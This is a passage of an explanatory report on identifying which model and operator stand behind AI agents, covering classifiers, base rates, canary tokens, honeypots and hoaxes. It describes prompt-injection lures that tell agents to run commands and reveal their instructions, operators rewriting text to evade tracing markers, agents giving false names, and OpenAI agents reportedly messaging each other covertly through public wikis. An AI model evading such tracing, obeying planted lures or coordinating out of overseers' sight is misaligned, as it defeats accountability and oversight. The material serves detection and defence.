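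White and colleagues also tried the program on agents they had not built. For five airlines' public chat assistants, the AUC was 0.867 with one conversation and 0.927 with 50, even after the researchers removed the airlines' names, disguised the destinations and dropped the opening messages. For suspected scammers on social media and WhatsApp, the AUC was 0.96, but it fell to 0.81 when the researchers removed messages that recurred across conversations. Removing those messages was the right way to test the program, but an investigator on a real case would keep them, since a shared script is evidence of a shared source.

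A matching prompt still doesn't prove that two agents have the same operator, since different customers can copy the same published prompt. An operator can also run agents with many different prompts. Close variants are hard to separate too. In the study, a classifier choosing between a prompt and its paraphrase was right less than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Five coding agents on GitHub

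Developers on GitHub propose code changes in pull requests, which contain one or more commits (saved changes, each with a short message). Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained an XGBoost classifier on 33,580 pull requests from five coding agents to identify which agent wrote each one. The classifier used 41 features of the commit messages, the pull request's layout and the code, and its overall F1 score was 97.2%.

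That average weights each agent by its number of pull requests, and OpenAI's Codex made 65% of them. If every agent counts equally, the average is about 89%. The classifier correctly identified only 57% of Claude Code's pull requests and attributed most of the others to Devin, a coding agent from another company.

Some of the accuracy also came from agents signing their work. Claude Code, for example, adds a line naming Claude as co-author, and the dataset's compilers had used that line to label its pull requests. A follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), removed such lines, along with links and the agents' names, and used a different classifier.

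| Agent | Pull requests | F1, original study | F1, signatures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,793 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,967 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Devin | 4,822 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 1,540 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Claude Code | 458 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The follow-up also changed the explanation of the earlier result. The most important feature in the original study was the share of commit messages with more than one line. A signature adds a line, so the classifier had partly been measuring signatures. Without signatures, the share of multi-line messages fell from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot. Codex's messages were recognisable because they were the shortest of all, although the original study had described them as detailed and multi-line.

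Writing style accounted for most of what remained. On a balanced sample, the descriptions and commit messages alone gave an F1 score of 0.89, while the code alone gave 0.59. The style also changes over time. When Ghaleb trained the classifier on the earliest 70% of pull requests and tested it on the rest, its average score across agents fell from 0.81 to 0.75.

Both studies identify products rather than models. Cursor lets its users choose among several companies' models, so the label "Cursor" doesn't show which model was used. On GitHub, though, the account that submitted the pull request may already identify the operator, and the classifier can then show which tool that person probably used.

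### A rare target and many false alarms

A high score in a balanced test can be misleading when the target is rare. Suppose a site has 10,000 agent sessions and 100 of them come from the model that an investigator wants to find. The classifier catches 96% of those and wrongly flags 4% of the rest. (All these figures are invented.)

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 96 | 4 | 100 |
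| Other models | 396 | 9,504 | 9,900 |

Of the 492 flagged sessions, 96 came from the target, so each flag has about a 20% chance of being right. If half of the 10,000 sessions had come from the target, about 96% of the same classifier's flags would have been right. To be right about 80% of the time when the target is this rare, the classifier could wrongly flag only 24 of the 9,900 other sessions, or 0.24%.

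In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) found the same effect in real data. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 GitHub projects, removed the agents' signatures, and trained detectors to separate agents' commits from people's. Agents made 5.9% of the commits in the most recent period. The best detector had an AUC of 0.859 but a precision of only 0.332.

In a typical thousand of these commits, about 59 would come from agents. The detector would find 29 of them and also flag about 59 that the researchers labelled as human. Some of these apparent false alarms may have been correct, because the researchers labelled any commit without a recognised signature as human, and users can switch signatures off. Even so, Horikawa and colleagues recommend using the scores to decide which commits to review first, not to label them.

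### When many sessions belong together

An investigator may have good reason to think that several sessions share an operator, for example because they used the same account. If the classifier's errors were independent, flags on a few such sessions would overcome a low base rate. In the invented example, the odds start at 1 to 99. A flag is 24 times as likely for the target as for another model (96% against 4%), so each flag multiplies the odds by 24.

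| Linked sessions, all flagged | Odds for the target | Chance that it is the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 to 99 | 20% |
| 2 | 576 to 99 | 85% |
| 3 | 13,824 to 99 | 99.3% |

A session that the classifier doesn't flag divides the odds by 24, so two flags and one miss leave the chance at 20%.

These sums can greatly exaggerate the evidence, because sessions from one operator tend to produce the same error. The operator may use the same agent software, server and instructions each time. If a slow server makes a Qwen agent pause like Claude on Monday, it will probably do so on Tuesday too. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 operators are genuine, and 1% of the others have a setup that always resembles the target. There would then be 99 lookalikes, so the chance of a correct identification could never rise much above 50%, however many sessions the investigator collected.

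White and colleagues' results suggest that repeated conversations overlap in this way. If their program's scores followed bell curves and the conversations were independent, averaging the scores from five conversations should have raised the AUC from 0.768 to about 0.95. It rose to only 0.83, and even 50 conversations gave only 0.943. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers combined the scores. But if two prompts make a model behave almost identically, more conversations of the same kind will add very little.

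Adding a different kind of evidence is more useful than adding more of the same kind. If the timing of an agent's clicks suggests the wrong model, a session on another task or a sample of the agent's writing is less likely to repeat the error.

### One model, several operators

Even a perfect model classifier would not identify the operator, because the developer, a customer and a government tester such as the UK AI Security Institute may all run the same released model. If the developer's own agents account for one in 1,000 of a site's sessions from that model, a session known to come from the model has only a one in 1,000 chance of being the developer's.

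Identifying the model can still narrow the search. A session that clearly came from Claude is unlikely to belong to an internal OpenAI agent, although OpenAI might run a rival's model for comparison. Investigators could also ask Anthropic or a cloud company that serves Claude for records, but there may be nobody to ask if the model is an open one such as Qwen.

An internal agent may also run on a model that the public has never used. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) described the agents on the German wiki as models that OpenAI was still training. Outsiders had no labelled sessions from those models, so they could not have trained a classifier to recognise them. A classifier trained on released models would have labelled the agents as the most similar released model or, at best, as "unknown". The results of switching between Midscene and Browser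 Use suggest that even the closest match could be meaningless if the agents also used unreleased software.

Horikawa and colleagues found that a detector can fail badly on an agent it wasn't trained on. A detector based on word frequencies separated Claude Code's commits from people's with an AUC of 0.86 when its training data included Claude Code. When they trained it only on other agents, the AUC was 0.524, barely better than guessing.

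A close match with a released model might at least suggest the right family. When Parikh tested a service sold as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the nearest match was the earlier Kimi K2. But models from different companies can also resemble each other. Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, gave answers closest to those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B, though Parikh cautions that this does not prove that one derives from the other. An unknown agent that writes like GPT might be an unreleased OpenAI model, or a rival's model trained on GPT's output.

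OpenAI could train a classifier on its own internal sessions, but it would seldom need one, because its logs would show more directly whether an agent was its own. Volunteers who searched for similar activity on other sites had no such logs. They could read the agents' posts but could not tell who was running the agents, and most of the sites they found had not been traced to any company, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

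### What an agent calls itself

An agent sometimes names its model, either when asked or in something it posts. The statement is evidence, but a model has no built-in label to look up. It learns from its training what AI assistants usually call themselves, and from its system prompt what to call itself in a particular product, and either source can be wrong.

*who do llms self identify as*, a study on the forum LessWrong, asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, without a system prompt. About 8% of all answers gave a wrong name, and for the median model fewer than 1% did. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but each model gave hundreds of answers.

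The errors are concentrated in certain models and languages. At least 95% of the wrong answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 named some version of Claude. When asked in Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its name once as ChatGPT and once as DeepSeek. Across all the models, errors were least common in English and most common in Japanese.

A model may give a false name because of its training data. The web contains a lot of text in which an assistant says it is ChatGPT, and a model trained on that text may repeat the claim. Distillation, in which a company trains a model on a stronger model's answers, could have the same effect. A consistent false name like Kimi's fits distillation well but doesn't prove it, since Claude sometimes claims to be a Chinese model too.

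*STEMMA* (2026), which used adversarial prompts to test how consistently models identify themselves, found that models that named the wrong maker mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An investigator who believed such statements would therefore blame those three companies too often.

Newer models are better at naming their family than their version. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models named the right family in 314 of 320 trials, but none gave its exact model name. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, also found that without a system prompt, the latest Claude and OpenAI models could not identify their version or tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus for Claude). Ordinary chat products supply that information in the system prompt.

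A system prompt can also replace the model's name with the product's. In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that a coding agent set to use Claude Opus called itself Sonnet 4 when asked which model it was. Someone replied that they had asked the same question and got "I'm Antigravity", the name of Google's coding product. To mislead people, an operator could just as easily instruct an agent to claim that it was ChatGPT.

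The wording of the question also matters. When models were asked leading questions in the LessWrong study, they falsely agreed to "Are you Qwen?" more often than to the same question with any other real name. An investigator will get a more reliable answer by asking an open question several times in English. Even then, a model may consistently misidentify itself, as Kimi did.

A self-description is more convincing when it contradicts what the operator claims and other evidence supports it. Parikh tested 96 services selling access to open models and found that 92 matched the model they advertised. One sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick called itself Gemma 4, a Google model. Its one-word answers also matched Gemma's, and it billed customers for the number of tokens Gemma 4 would have counted in each message. Parikh concluded that the service was running Gemma 4.

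## Using planted markers to trace an agent

Thousands of agents can share a browser fingerprint or a writing style, so these traits may not identify a particular agent. A site owner can instead show each visitor different text and watch where it turns up. If only one visitor is shown the name of an invented town, Larrymouth, and a chatbot later mentions it, the text probably passed from that visitor to the chatbot. Security researchers call such a planted string a canary. Canaries can link a crawler to a product or an agent to the account behind it. Related lures can distinguish a language model from ordinary attack scripts.

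### From a crawler to a chatbot

Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, investigated which crawlers supply text to which chatbots. They set up 20 websites about invented people and companies, each with ten blanks for details such as a home town or a product name. Software filled the blanks with different values for each new visitor and recorded which values each visitor received. It counted requests with the same user-agent string and from the same network as one visitor, and the average site had 592 visitors.

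After two months, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about every site. In the first question, they described the person or company without revealing any planted value, and told the chatbot to search the internet. In a follow-up, they asked whether other versions of the website existed. They then searched the answers for planted values.

The researchers linked a chatbot to a visitor only if the chatbot's answers contained at least two of that visitor's values. They put the chance of a coincidence at about one in 1,000 for one value and one in a million for two. But those odds are for a single visitor chosen in advance, and a chatbot that makes up an answer could match any of several hundred visitors. The smallest pool held 4,761 values, so a random guess from it would match some visitor's value about 12% of the time. If a chatbot guessed all ten details from pools of that size, it would match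 two values from the same visitor about once in 850 attempts. Requiring two values therefore still prevents many more coincidental matches than requiring one.

Eighteen of the 22 chatbots returned planted values. DeepSeek, Hunyuan, GLM and Liquid returned none. These are some of the links:

| Chatbot | Name given by the visitor that received the values | Publicly documented link? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OAI-SearchBot | Yes |
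| Claude | Bravebot | Yes |
| Copilot | Bingbot | Yes |
| Perplexity | PerplexityBot | Yes |
| Perplexity | Googlebot | No |
| Grok | Googlebot, Chrome, Safari | No |
| Kimi | Googlebot and many browser names | No |
| Solar | Chrome, Safari, Firefox, Edge | No |

Bravebot in the second row belongs to the search engine Brave, not to Anthropic. Claude uses Brave's index for web searches. Two other chatbots, Venice and Mistral's Vibe, also returned Bravebot's values, so a value given to Bravebot could reach at least three companies' products. Ten of the 18 chatbots returned text that the sites had shown to Google's, Microsoft's or Brave's search crawler. The researchers checked that the Googlebot visits behind these links came from Google's own network, so impostors are an unlikely explanation.

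The links to browser names are harder to interpret. The "Chrome" visitor whose text reached Grok could belong to xAI or to a company that sells page contents to xAI. Unrelated visitors with the same browser version and network would have received the same values.

Poorly chosen values could have caused many false links. In the first round, the researchers found 2,325 planted values in the chatbots' answers and discarded 928 of them. Of these, 618 were numbers or dates, which a chatbot may mention for other reasons, such as giving 2024 as the end of its training data. The software had accidentally reused another 207, and 102 were parts of longer values, such as "Port" in "West Port".

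A planted value can also reappear well after the crawler's visit, so the date of an answer is a poor guide to the date of the crawl. When the researchers took ten of the sites offline, seven of the eight chatbots that had returned search crawlers' text in the first round still did so a week later.

### Lures for language models

A honeypot is a decoy computer that its owner leaves open to attack in order to study the attackers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) adapted honeypots to find AI agents among the scripts that constantly try to break into computers on the internet. Their decoys, at ten internet addresses, accepted connections over SSH, a common way to control a computer remotely.

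The login screen displayed an instruction for language models to run a meaningless command, `cat8193`, before doing anything else. Another message required the name of the first US president as part of the command. An ordinary script would ignore these instructions, but a curious person might follow them, so the researchers also timed the replies. Their own GPT-4o test agents typically answered within 1.7 seconds, less time than a person needs to read the message and type a reply.

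In about three months, the decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight possible agents. One of these had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person who had complied with the request.

By December 2025, the project's dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, showed 16,629,593 attempts, of which 14 had passed the first test and three had passed both. The 14 came from only seven addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 agents.

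These counts are a poor measure of how many attackers used AI, because an agent that ignored the message looked like any other script. The timing test is also less reliable now, because an agent that reasons for ten seconds before each command would look like a person.

A visit to a planted link is even weaker evidence. *Prompt Injection Experiment* describes a personal web page where the owner planted instructions for agents to query a particular address. The owner logged 48 outside requests. Eleven carried the label of one of the instructions, but none of those included the information the instruction asked for. Several came from GPTBot and Baiduspider, crawlers that may simply have followed the address as a link.

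Similarly, when an intruder takes bait made for humans, such as a fake password file, this doesn't show whether the intruder is a person or an agent. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026) discusses a study by the security company Horizon3.ai in which human testers took such bait about 37% of the time.

Thinkst, which makes canaries for companies, argues that agents are at least as easy to bait as people because they pursue their objectives so persistently. It also offers lures that trigger a model's safety restrictions. But in *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), Thinkst doubts that these will work for long, since real attackers will probably use models without restrictions.

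By November 2026, planted instructions had become unreliable against the best models. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) found that they often failed on models such as Claude Opus 5 and immediately alerted the agent to the trap. The researchers instead built decoy services that require useful information in exchange for something an attacker wants. One offers access keys for a set of substations. To connect, an agent must name its model, and to get the keys, it must explain in writing why it needs them.

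Agents often began with a false name, usually that of a retired model. One agent running on Grok 4.6 sent 123 connection requests under 69 different names or spellings. The first name an agent gave was correct in 76% of runs. Accuracy rose to 89% when the researchers skipped badly formed names and those on a list of names that agents commonly borrow.

When an agent gave no usable name, a classifier compared its written explanations with samples from known models. The combined method picked the right model out of 15 in 90% to 92% of runs on two of the decoys. When the researchers told agents to lie about their model, the names became useless, but the writing still helped identify the model.

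The decoys can also identify the agent software. For example, a decoy service can delay its reply and measure how long the client waits before giving up, since this time varies between programs. Some programs hide part of a password before passing it to the model, so the agent later tries to log in with the shortened version. Using tests like these, Pasquini and colleagues picked the right program out of four in 92% of runs.

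A result such as "Claude Sonnet 5 running in Hermes Agent" suggests which company may hold records of the model's calls, but it doesn't identify the attacker.

### From an agent to an account

Chocron and colleagues propose using a canary, a piece of planted text, to find the right records. An agent has to send much of what it reads to its model, so if another company hosts the model, the planted text ends up in that company's logs, next to the customer's account. The host may be the developer or a service such as OpenRouter, which serves many companies' models.

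Suppose an agent is flooding a shop's support desk with abusive refund demands. The procedure would go like this:

1. The shop reports the problem to an organisation that hosts have authorised to make requests, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team.
2. That organisation arranges for the next reply to include a unique reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, and notes when the agent receives it.
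3. It sends the code and a narrow time window to every participating host, since it may not know which one serves the agent.
4. Each host searches the model inputs from sessions active in that window.
5. A host that finds the code can warn or suspend the customer, or pass the result on for investigation or legal process.

If it never accepts incoming messages, the organisation has to predict where the agent will go next and plant the code there. A wrong guess produces no match, but doesn't incriminate anyone.

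In tests where operators did not try to avoid detection, a simple text search found every code planted in conversations and in the hacking exercises. The main difficulty is getting the code to the model. A voice agent may mishear it, and a browsing agent may leave it out when summarising the page. Codes in file names and visible text survived such processing better than codes in hidden parts of a page.

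An operator who wants to avoid detection can filter out anything that looks like a code. Chocron and colleagues found that such filtering made an agent less successful at 15 web hacking exercises. The agent succeeded in 46% of sessions without a filter, 27% with a filter that removed identifiers in general, and 9% with one that looked specifically for planted markers. Rewriting can still remove an exact code, so the researchers developed a second kind of marker for determined opponents.

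The second kind is a combination of ordinary properties, such as a caller's mood and way of speaking, or a web page's subject and layout. For conversations, the organisation might secretly pick five properties from a list of 30, which allows 142,506 combinations. It works them into text that the agent will read. The host then uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of the five.

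The researchers assumed an opponent who knows the full list of properties, how many the organisation picks and how many the host requires for a match, but not which ones the organisation picked. The opponent can change or discard anything before it reaches the model, but cannot alter the host's logs. The table shows how often the host found marked sessions when the organisation planted five properties.

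| Setting | Properties needed for a match | No rewriting | General rewriting | Rewriting aimed at the listed properties | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even the smallest of these false-match rates is too high to identify a customer from one search. If, hypothetically, 10,000 conversations were active in the window, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches and at most one true match. Planting nine properties and requiring six reduced the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but the host then found only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore describe the result as a ranked list for the host to review. An exact code is much stronger evidence if it reaches the model.

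The detection rates may also be somewhat inflated. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more material, and the researchers did not compare samples of equal length. The false-match rate for hacking came from only 150 sessions. The conversations were synthetic, and nobody tested the method on a commercial host's live traffic.

Targeted rewriting clearly worked best on conversations, but it damaged them. In a test with nine planted properties, it more than doubled message length and removed 28% of named entities and 27% of numbers. An opponent could instead discard every conversation that contained enough of the listed properties, but at the stricter setting this would also discard 84% of unmarked conversations. A scammer could hardly run a business while losing that many conversations, although an operator with one important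 target might accept that loss.

Planting the properties might interfere with an agent's work. With no filter, the hacking agent's success rate ranged from 21% to 50%, depending on how many properties the pages contained, compared with 46% on unmarked pages. The group with the 21% rate had only 28 sessions, too few to tell whether the properties caused the difference.

### When the search finds nobody, or the wrong account

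This kind of tracing works only if the agent is still running, and so can still be given a marker, or has already read text that no one else was shown. A shop that prints a different order number on every page, for example, may have planted a suitable marker without meaning to.

The host must also have kept the model's inputs and be willing to search them. Chocron and colleagues assume an honest host and exclude agents whose operators run the model on their own machines. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a particular company was not involved, because the operator may be running an open model privately, the host may have deleted its logs, or the marker may never have reached the model.

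The search could find a developer's internal agent only if the developer included its own training and testing sessions. A match could then show whether the session belonged to a customer or to the developer, which addresses and signatures usually don't reveal. A developer that searched only customer accounts could truthfully report no match even if its own agent was responsible.

Even a correct match may lead to an intermediary. *TRACE* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents often reach users through resellers. The host may know only the reseller's account, and the reseller would then have to search its own records. An account holder can also be a victim. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that several attackers ran their AI workloads through other people's exposed systems. One group started doing this after it used up its credits with a paid provider. The host would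 then find the account of the person whose system the attackers were using.

A match also shows only that a session contained the marker, not that the session caused harm. An employee at the shop might paste the abusive exchange into a chatbot and ask for help with a reply. The employee's session would then contain RMA-7T4Q19, perhaps within the same few minutes. Somebody who knew the code could also email it to an innocent person whose assistant reads incoming mail. Before acting on a match, the host should check that the session also produced the messages the shop received.

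### Privacy and harm to other people's agents

Searching for one agent means examining the sessions of every customer who was active at the time. In Chocron and colleagues' design, the host runs the search internally, and the organisation that requested it sees no unrelated conversations. Customers may still object to a company scanning their private conversations in response to a stranger's complaint. Looking for moods and topics is more intrusive than looking for a random code, because a classifier has to assess what each conversation is about.

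People could also make false reports to find out who is behind an agent. A retailer could plant a code and claim that an agent was causing harm to learn which rival is checking its prices, and a company could do the same to get the name of a journalist whose agent is reading its public records. Chocron and colleagues would accept requests only from authorised parties, limit their number, keep records of them and review each one before anyone acts. The host can also stop any abuse by the agent without revealing the customer's name. These safeguards depend on the host's judgement, and a false report from an authorised organisation would be the hardest to catch. A user can avoid some of these problems by letting the agent carry signed proof of delegation, but people who want anonymity won't provide it.

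A marker can be harmless text, but a lure that gives an agent instructions may affect someone who has done nothing wrong. Reworr and Volkov's first request could do little damage, because the agent only had to type a meaningless word on the decoy. They then asked agents that complied to reveal their original instructions. A customer's shopping assistant that obeyed a similar request on an ordinary website might disclose private information.

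*Cloak, Honey, Trap* demonstrates ways to make an agent run untrusted code, which could even give a defender access to the machine the agent runs on. Pasquini and colleagues regard taking over an attacker's machine as a form of hacking back and say it is not generally applicable. The defender may not know whose machine it is. It could belong to a customer whose agent has misunderstood a task, or to a victim whose system an attacker is using, as in the cases Zenity found.

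## Telling agents from people who imitate them

Sometimes the only evidence of an agent is a public post or a screenshot, and a person may have faked either one. Outsiders can't check addresses and signatures if the site's owner won't share the logs, but they can still consider how hard it would have been for a person to produce the same evidence.

### Motives and a hoax from 2024

Some people pose as agents for a joke, and others for publicity or money. Moltbook, a social network for agents, opened in January 2026 and drew worldwide attention for posts in which agents seemed to claim consciousness or plot against humanity. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that a cryptocurrency that capitalized on the idea of sentient machines rose 1,800%, giving its holders a reason to make agents sound sentient. Li also reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute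 traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed on the site. A critic of an AI company could likewise invent messages to discredit it, and a spammer could blame an agent for their own abuse.

In June 2024, an account on X that often supported Donald Trump posted what looked like a ChatGPT error message. It included an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration and a notice that the user's credits had run out. The Daily Dot reported that many readers took it as proof of Russian interference, although others thought it looked wrong.

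OpenAI's *Hoax* (2024) concluded that the message was a fake, apparently made by hand, probably by someone in the United States. The message imitated JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, but broke the format's rules and got the name of OpenAI's model wrong. Anyone could have spotted these errors, though badly written software can make similar ones.

OpenAI also had records showing that its models had written the account's earlier replies, on subjects from fantasy gaming to whether the world is flat. The user had mostly told the model to be argumentative. One reply contained an insult that the model had not written. The account had therefore posted genuine model output, altered model output and a forgery. A reader who correctly recognised the earlier replies as AI-written would have been more likely to believe the forgery.

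Text alone is seldom enough to tell whether a person or an agent is posting. A person can paste a model's answer under their own name, change one sentence of it, or ask a chatbot to write like a rebellious agent.

### Speed and volume

On 31 January 2026, a Moltbook account posted 4,999 messages in one minute, most or all of them carrying a slogan that ended "No more humans". *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) attributes 7,179 posts from that day to two spam campaigns, probably run by one person through two accounts. Nobody can type 83 posts a second, so the posting was certainly automated. But a person can repeat a slogan with a few lines of code and no language model, and Moltbook then had no limit on how fast an account could post.

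A fast reply is better evidence of an agent if it responds to something new. *Fast Response or Silence* (2026) examined 223,316 Moltbook messages and found that fewer than one in ten received a reply within an hour. When a reply came, the median delay was about 4.6 seconds, too short for a person to read a message and write a thoughtful answer. A script could send "Great point!" just as quickly, so an investigator has to check whether the replies fit the messages.

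It is hard for a person to fake thousands of quick, relevant replies without a language model, and a person who uses one for this is running an agent. Imitating a slow agent takes no extra effort, because people already reply slowly.

### Regular intervals and hours of activity

An agent built with OpenClaw wakes on a schedule, called a heartbeat, to check for things to do. On Moltbook the recommended interval was at least four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while a person prompting it would interrupt the rhythm. To measure this, Li used the coefficient of variation:

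CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

The standard deviation measures how far the intervals typically lie from their mean. Li treated accounts with a coefficient of variation (CoV, the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. These invented examples show how the measure works.

| Intervals between posts | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV | Li's label |
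|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours | 4 hours | 0.35 hours | 0.09 | Autonomous |
| 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours | 4 hours | 4.6 hours | 1.2 | Human-influenced |
| Thirty of 4 hours and one of 44 hours | 5.3 hours | 7.1 hours | 1.3 | Human-influenced |

Li collected 226,938 posts from Moltbook's first two weeks and calculated the CoV for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. The test labelled 15.3% of them autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, and left 29.9% undecided. The other 82% of accounts had posted too little to classify.

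These percentages are much less certain than they look, because the heartbeat only wakes the agent, which then decides whether to post. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its CoV is √(1 − p). An agent that posts on half of its wakes therefore scores 0.71 and is labelled "undecided", even though no human has intervened. It would have to post on more than three quarters of its wakes to be labelled autonomous.

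A break in service can make an agent that posts regularly look human. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February. As the last row of the table shows, one such gap causes an agent that otherwise posts every four hours to be classified as human-influenced, unless the calculation leaves out the gap. Li also computed the share of autonomous accounts over shorter periods. After the restart it was 47.9% and then 39.3%, far above the 15.3% for the full two weeks. The gap could explain part of the difference, though the mix of active accounts had also changed.

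The regular accounts may not have been following the heartbeat either. Their median rate was 11.3 posts a day, or about one every two hours, but a four-hour cycle wakes an agent only six times a day. Some may have been simple scripts on a timer.

Li supports the test mainly with evidence from the restart, when owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li takes to mean that human-operated accounts returned first. But Li contradicts this elsewhere, saying that the autonomous share was high after the restart because scheduled agents needed no reconnecting and came back before the humans. Li also had no set of posts whose origin was known, and the timing was not significantly associated with either the posts' content or details of the accounts' owners.

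Other research suggests that irregular timing is common among automated accounts. *Form Without Function* (2026) measured the intervals between all actions, including comments, for 100 of the most active accounts. It classed 99 as irregular, yet their median intervals were under four minutes, and the busiest account made 58,995 posts and comments with a median interval of 0.012 seconds. Li counted only posts, because comments often respond to other people's activity. The two results therefore don't directly contradict each other, but they show that a high CoV is poor evidence of a human.

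*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a much lower estimate of human involvement. Based on posting patterns and statements in profiles, it estimated that 15% to 20% of active posters had some human steering. The study first removed spam, which made up 58% of its raw posts, and it also had no known cases to check against. The gap between 15% and 55% shows how uncertain the true figure is.

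Regular timing is also easy to fake. Li argues that keeping to a four-hour rhythm for dozens of posts takes sustained effort, but concedes that an operator could schedule prompts. A person can write thirty posts in one day and have a program publish one every four hours. Activity around the clock, like MJ Rathbun's 59-hour stretch, doesn't rule out a queue of prepared posts or several people working in shifts.

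### Account ownership

Verifying an account's owner does not show that the account belongs to a real agent. Moltbook asked owners to claim their agents through an account on X, but this confirmed only who had registered the agent. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI or "just a human with a script". Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but its database listed about 17,000 human owners, roughly one for every 88 agents.

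The owner of an account may not have written its posts either. Wiz, a cloud security company, found that Moltbook's database exposed the access tokens of all the registered agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* describes such a token as effectively an agent's proof of identity, because anyone who holds it can act as the agent. Until Moltbook fixed the flaw, anyone who found it could take over any account.

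Outsiders could also rewrite other accounts' posts without a token. Wiz tested this by changing the title and text of a live post, and Moltbook fixed the flaw early on 1 February. A post from the site's first days might therefore appear under a real agent's name but contain words that someone else inserted later. This undermines research on the posts that made Moltbook famous, though Wiz's test doesn't show that anyone other than researchers used the flaw.

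Moltbook soon added a CAPTCHA, a test meant in this case to admit agents and keep people out. Imitators could pass it with little effort. 10a Labs notes that a person could solve it by hand or have a language model solve it, then post by script.

Signs of shared control can still expose a group of accounts that are presented as independent. Li found four accounts that had written 131,399 comments, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of them commented on the same post, the second comment typically came 12 seconds after the first. Unrelated agents would be unlikely to comment so close together on 877 posts, so one automated system probably controlled the accounts. The wording of the comments did not reveal this, because it was more varied than usual.

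### Server timestamps and archive copies

Dates are the best defence against people who copy a story after reading about it, but how reliable a date is depends on who recorded it. Anyone can type "12 June" into a post or edit a screenshot. A server's timestamp, such as the one in a wiki's edit history, is harder to change because the forger must control the server or break into it. The site's administrator could still change it, and Moltbook's open database shows that outsiders occasionally can too.

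A copy in an independent web archive is stronger evidence still. If the archive saved a page on 20 June, the text existed by that date, whatever the site's owner does later. A forger could backdate the page only by compromising the archive or persuading its staff to lie. The copy doesn't show who wrote the text. A missing copy means little, since archives miss most obscure pages.

These tests mattered after 4 September 2026, when researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki to exchange messages. The researchers' data included the strange names the agents gave themselves and phrases they reused. Axios reported that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the data to his own agent and told it to search for the same traits, and that within hours he was sharing more sites. A hoaxer could have used the same data to imitate the agents.

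People reportedly posted fakes. In one case, a user is said to have added invented text to a genuine transcript on the site anna.fyi. This claim comes from a machine-written summary and has not been established, but such a forgery would be easy to make and hard to detect by reading. The names, tasks and writing style in the genuine part would match the wiki, so a reader who checked a few of those lines could trust the whole transcript.

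An investigator should therefore date each passage separately. Comparing the page with a copy saved before the user's edit would show which lines were added. If there is no such copy, the site's edit history might show which account added them and when. If neither exists, the investigator should treat any passage that doesn't also appear in an independent record as unconfirmed.

### Details that were not yet public

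A post that provably predates publicity carries more weight because a copycat had nothing to copy. Suppose an investigator thinks a post equally likely to be genuine or a hoax, and it contains a peculiar username that the agents always used. If half of all hoaxers would copy the name after reading about it, finding it raises the chance that the post is genuine only from 50% to 67%. Before publication, a hoaxer might hit on the name once in 10,000 attempts, and the same discovery would raise the chance to 99.99%. (All these figures are invented.)

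*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes a high school teacher's chemistry wiki where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July, leaving links to help one another with tasks. If those dates come from the wiki's edit history, nobody inspired by the September report could have made the edits. An earlier prankster or someone with inside knowledge could have, but would have needed a reason to leave obscure task notes where hardly anyone would read them. The dates are evidence against a hoax, but they don't show which company ran the agents.

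Investigators can preserve this test by holding back a few details, as police sometimes do to screen out false confessions. A hoaxer would then have to guess the details or get them from somebody who knew. But volunteers can't search other sites for details they haven't been given. Publishing everything helps people find more genuine activity, but makes it harder to be sure that anything found later is genuine.

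### When a person and an agent share the work

Many posts are shaped by both a person and an agent. 10a Labs describes Moltbook's agents as having "delegated agency", because people write the files that set an agent's personality, beliefs and posting rules, and the agent acts within them. How much a post reveals about the model depends on which decisions the person left to the model.

| What the person does | What the agent does | What the post is evidence of |
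|---|---|---|
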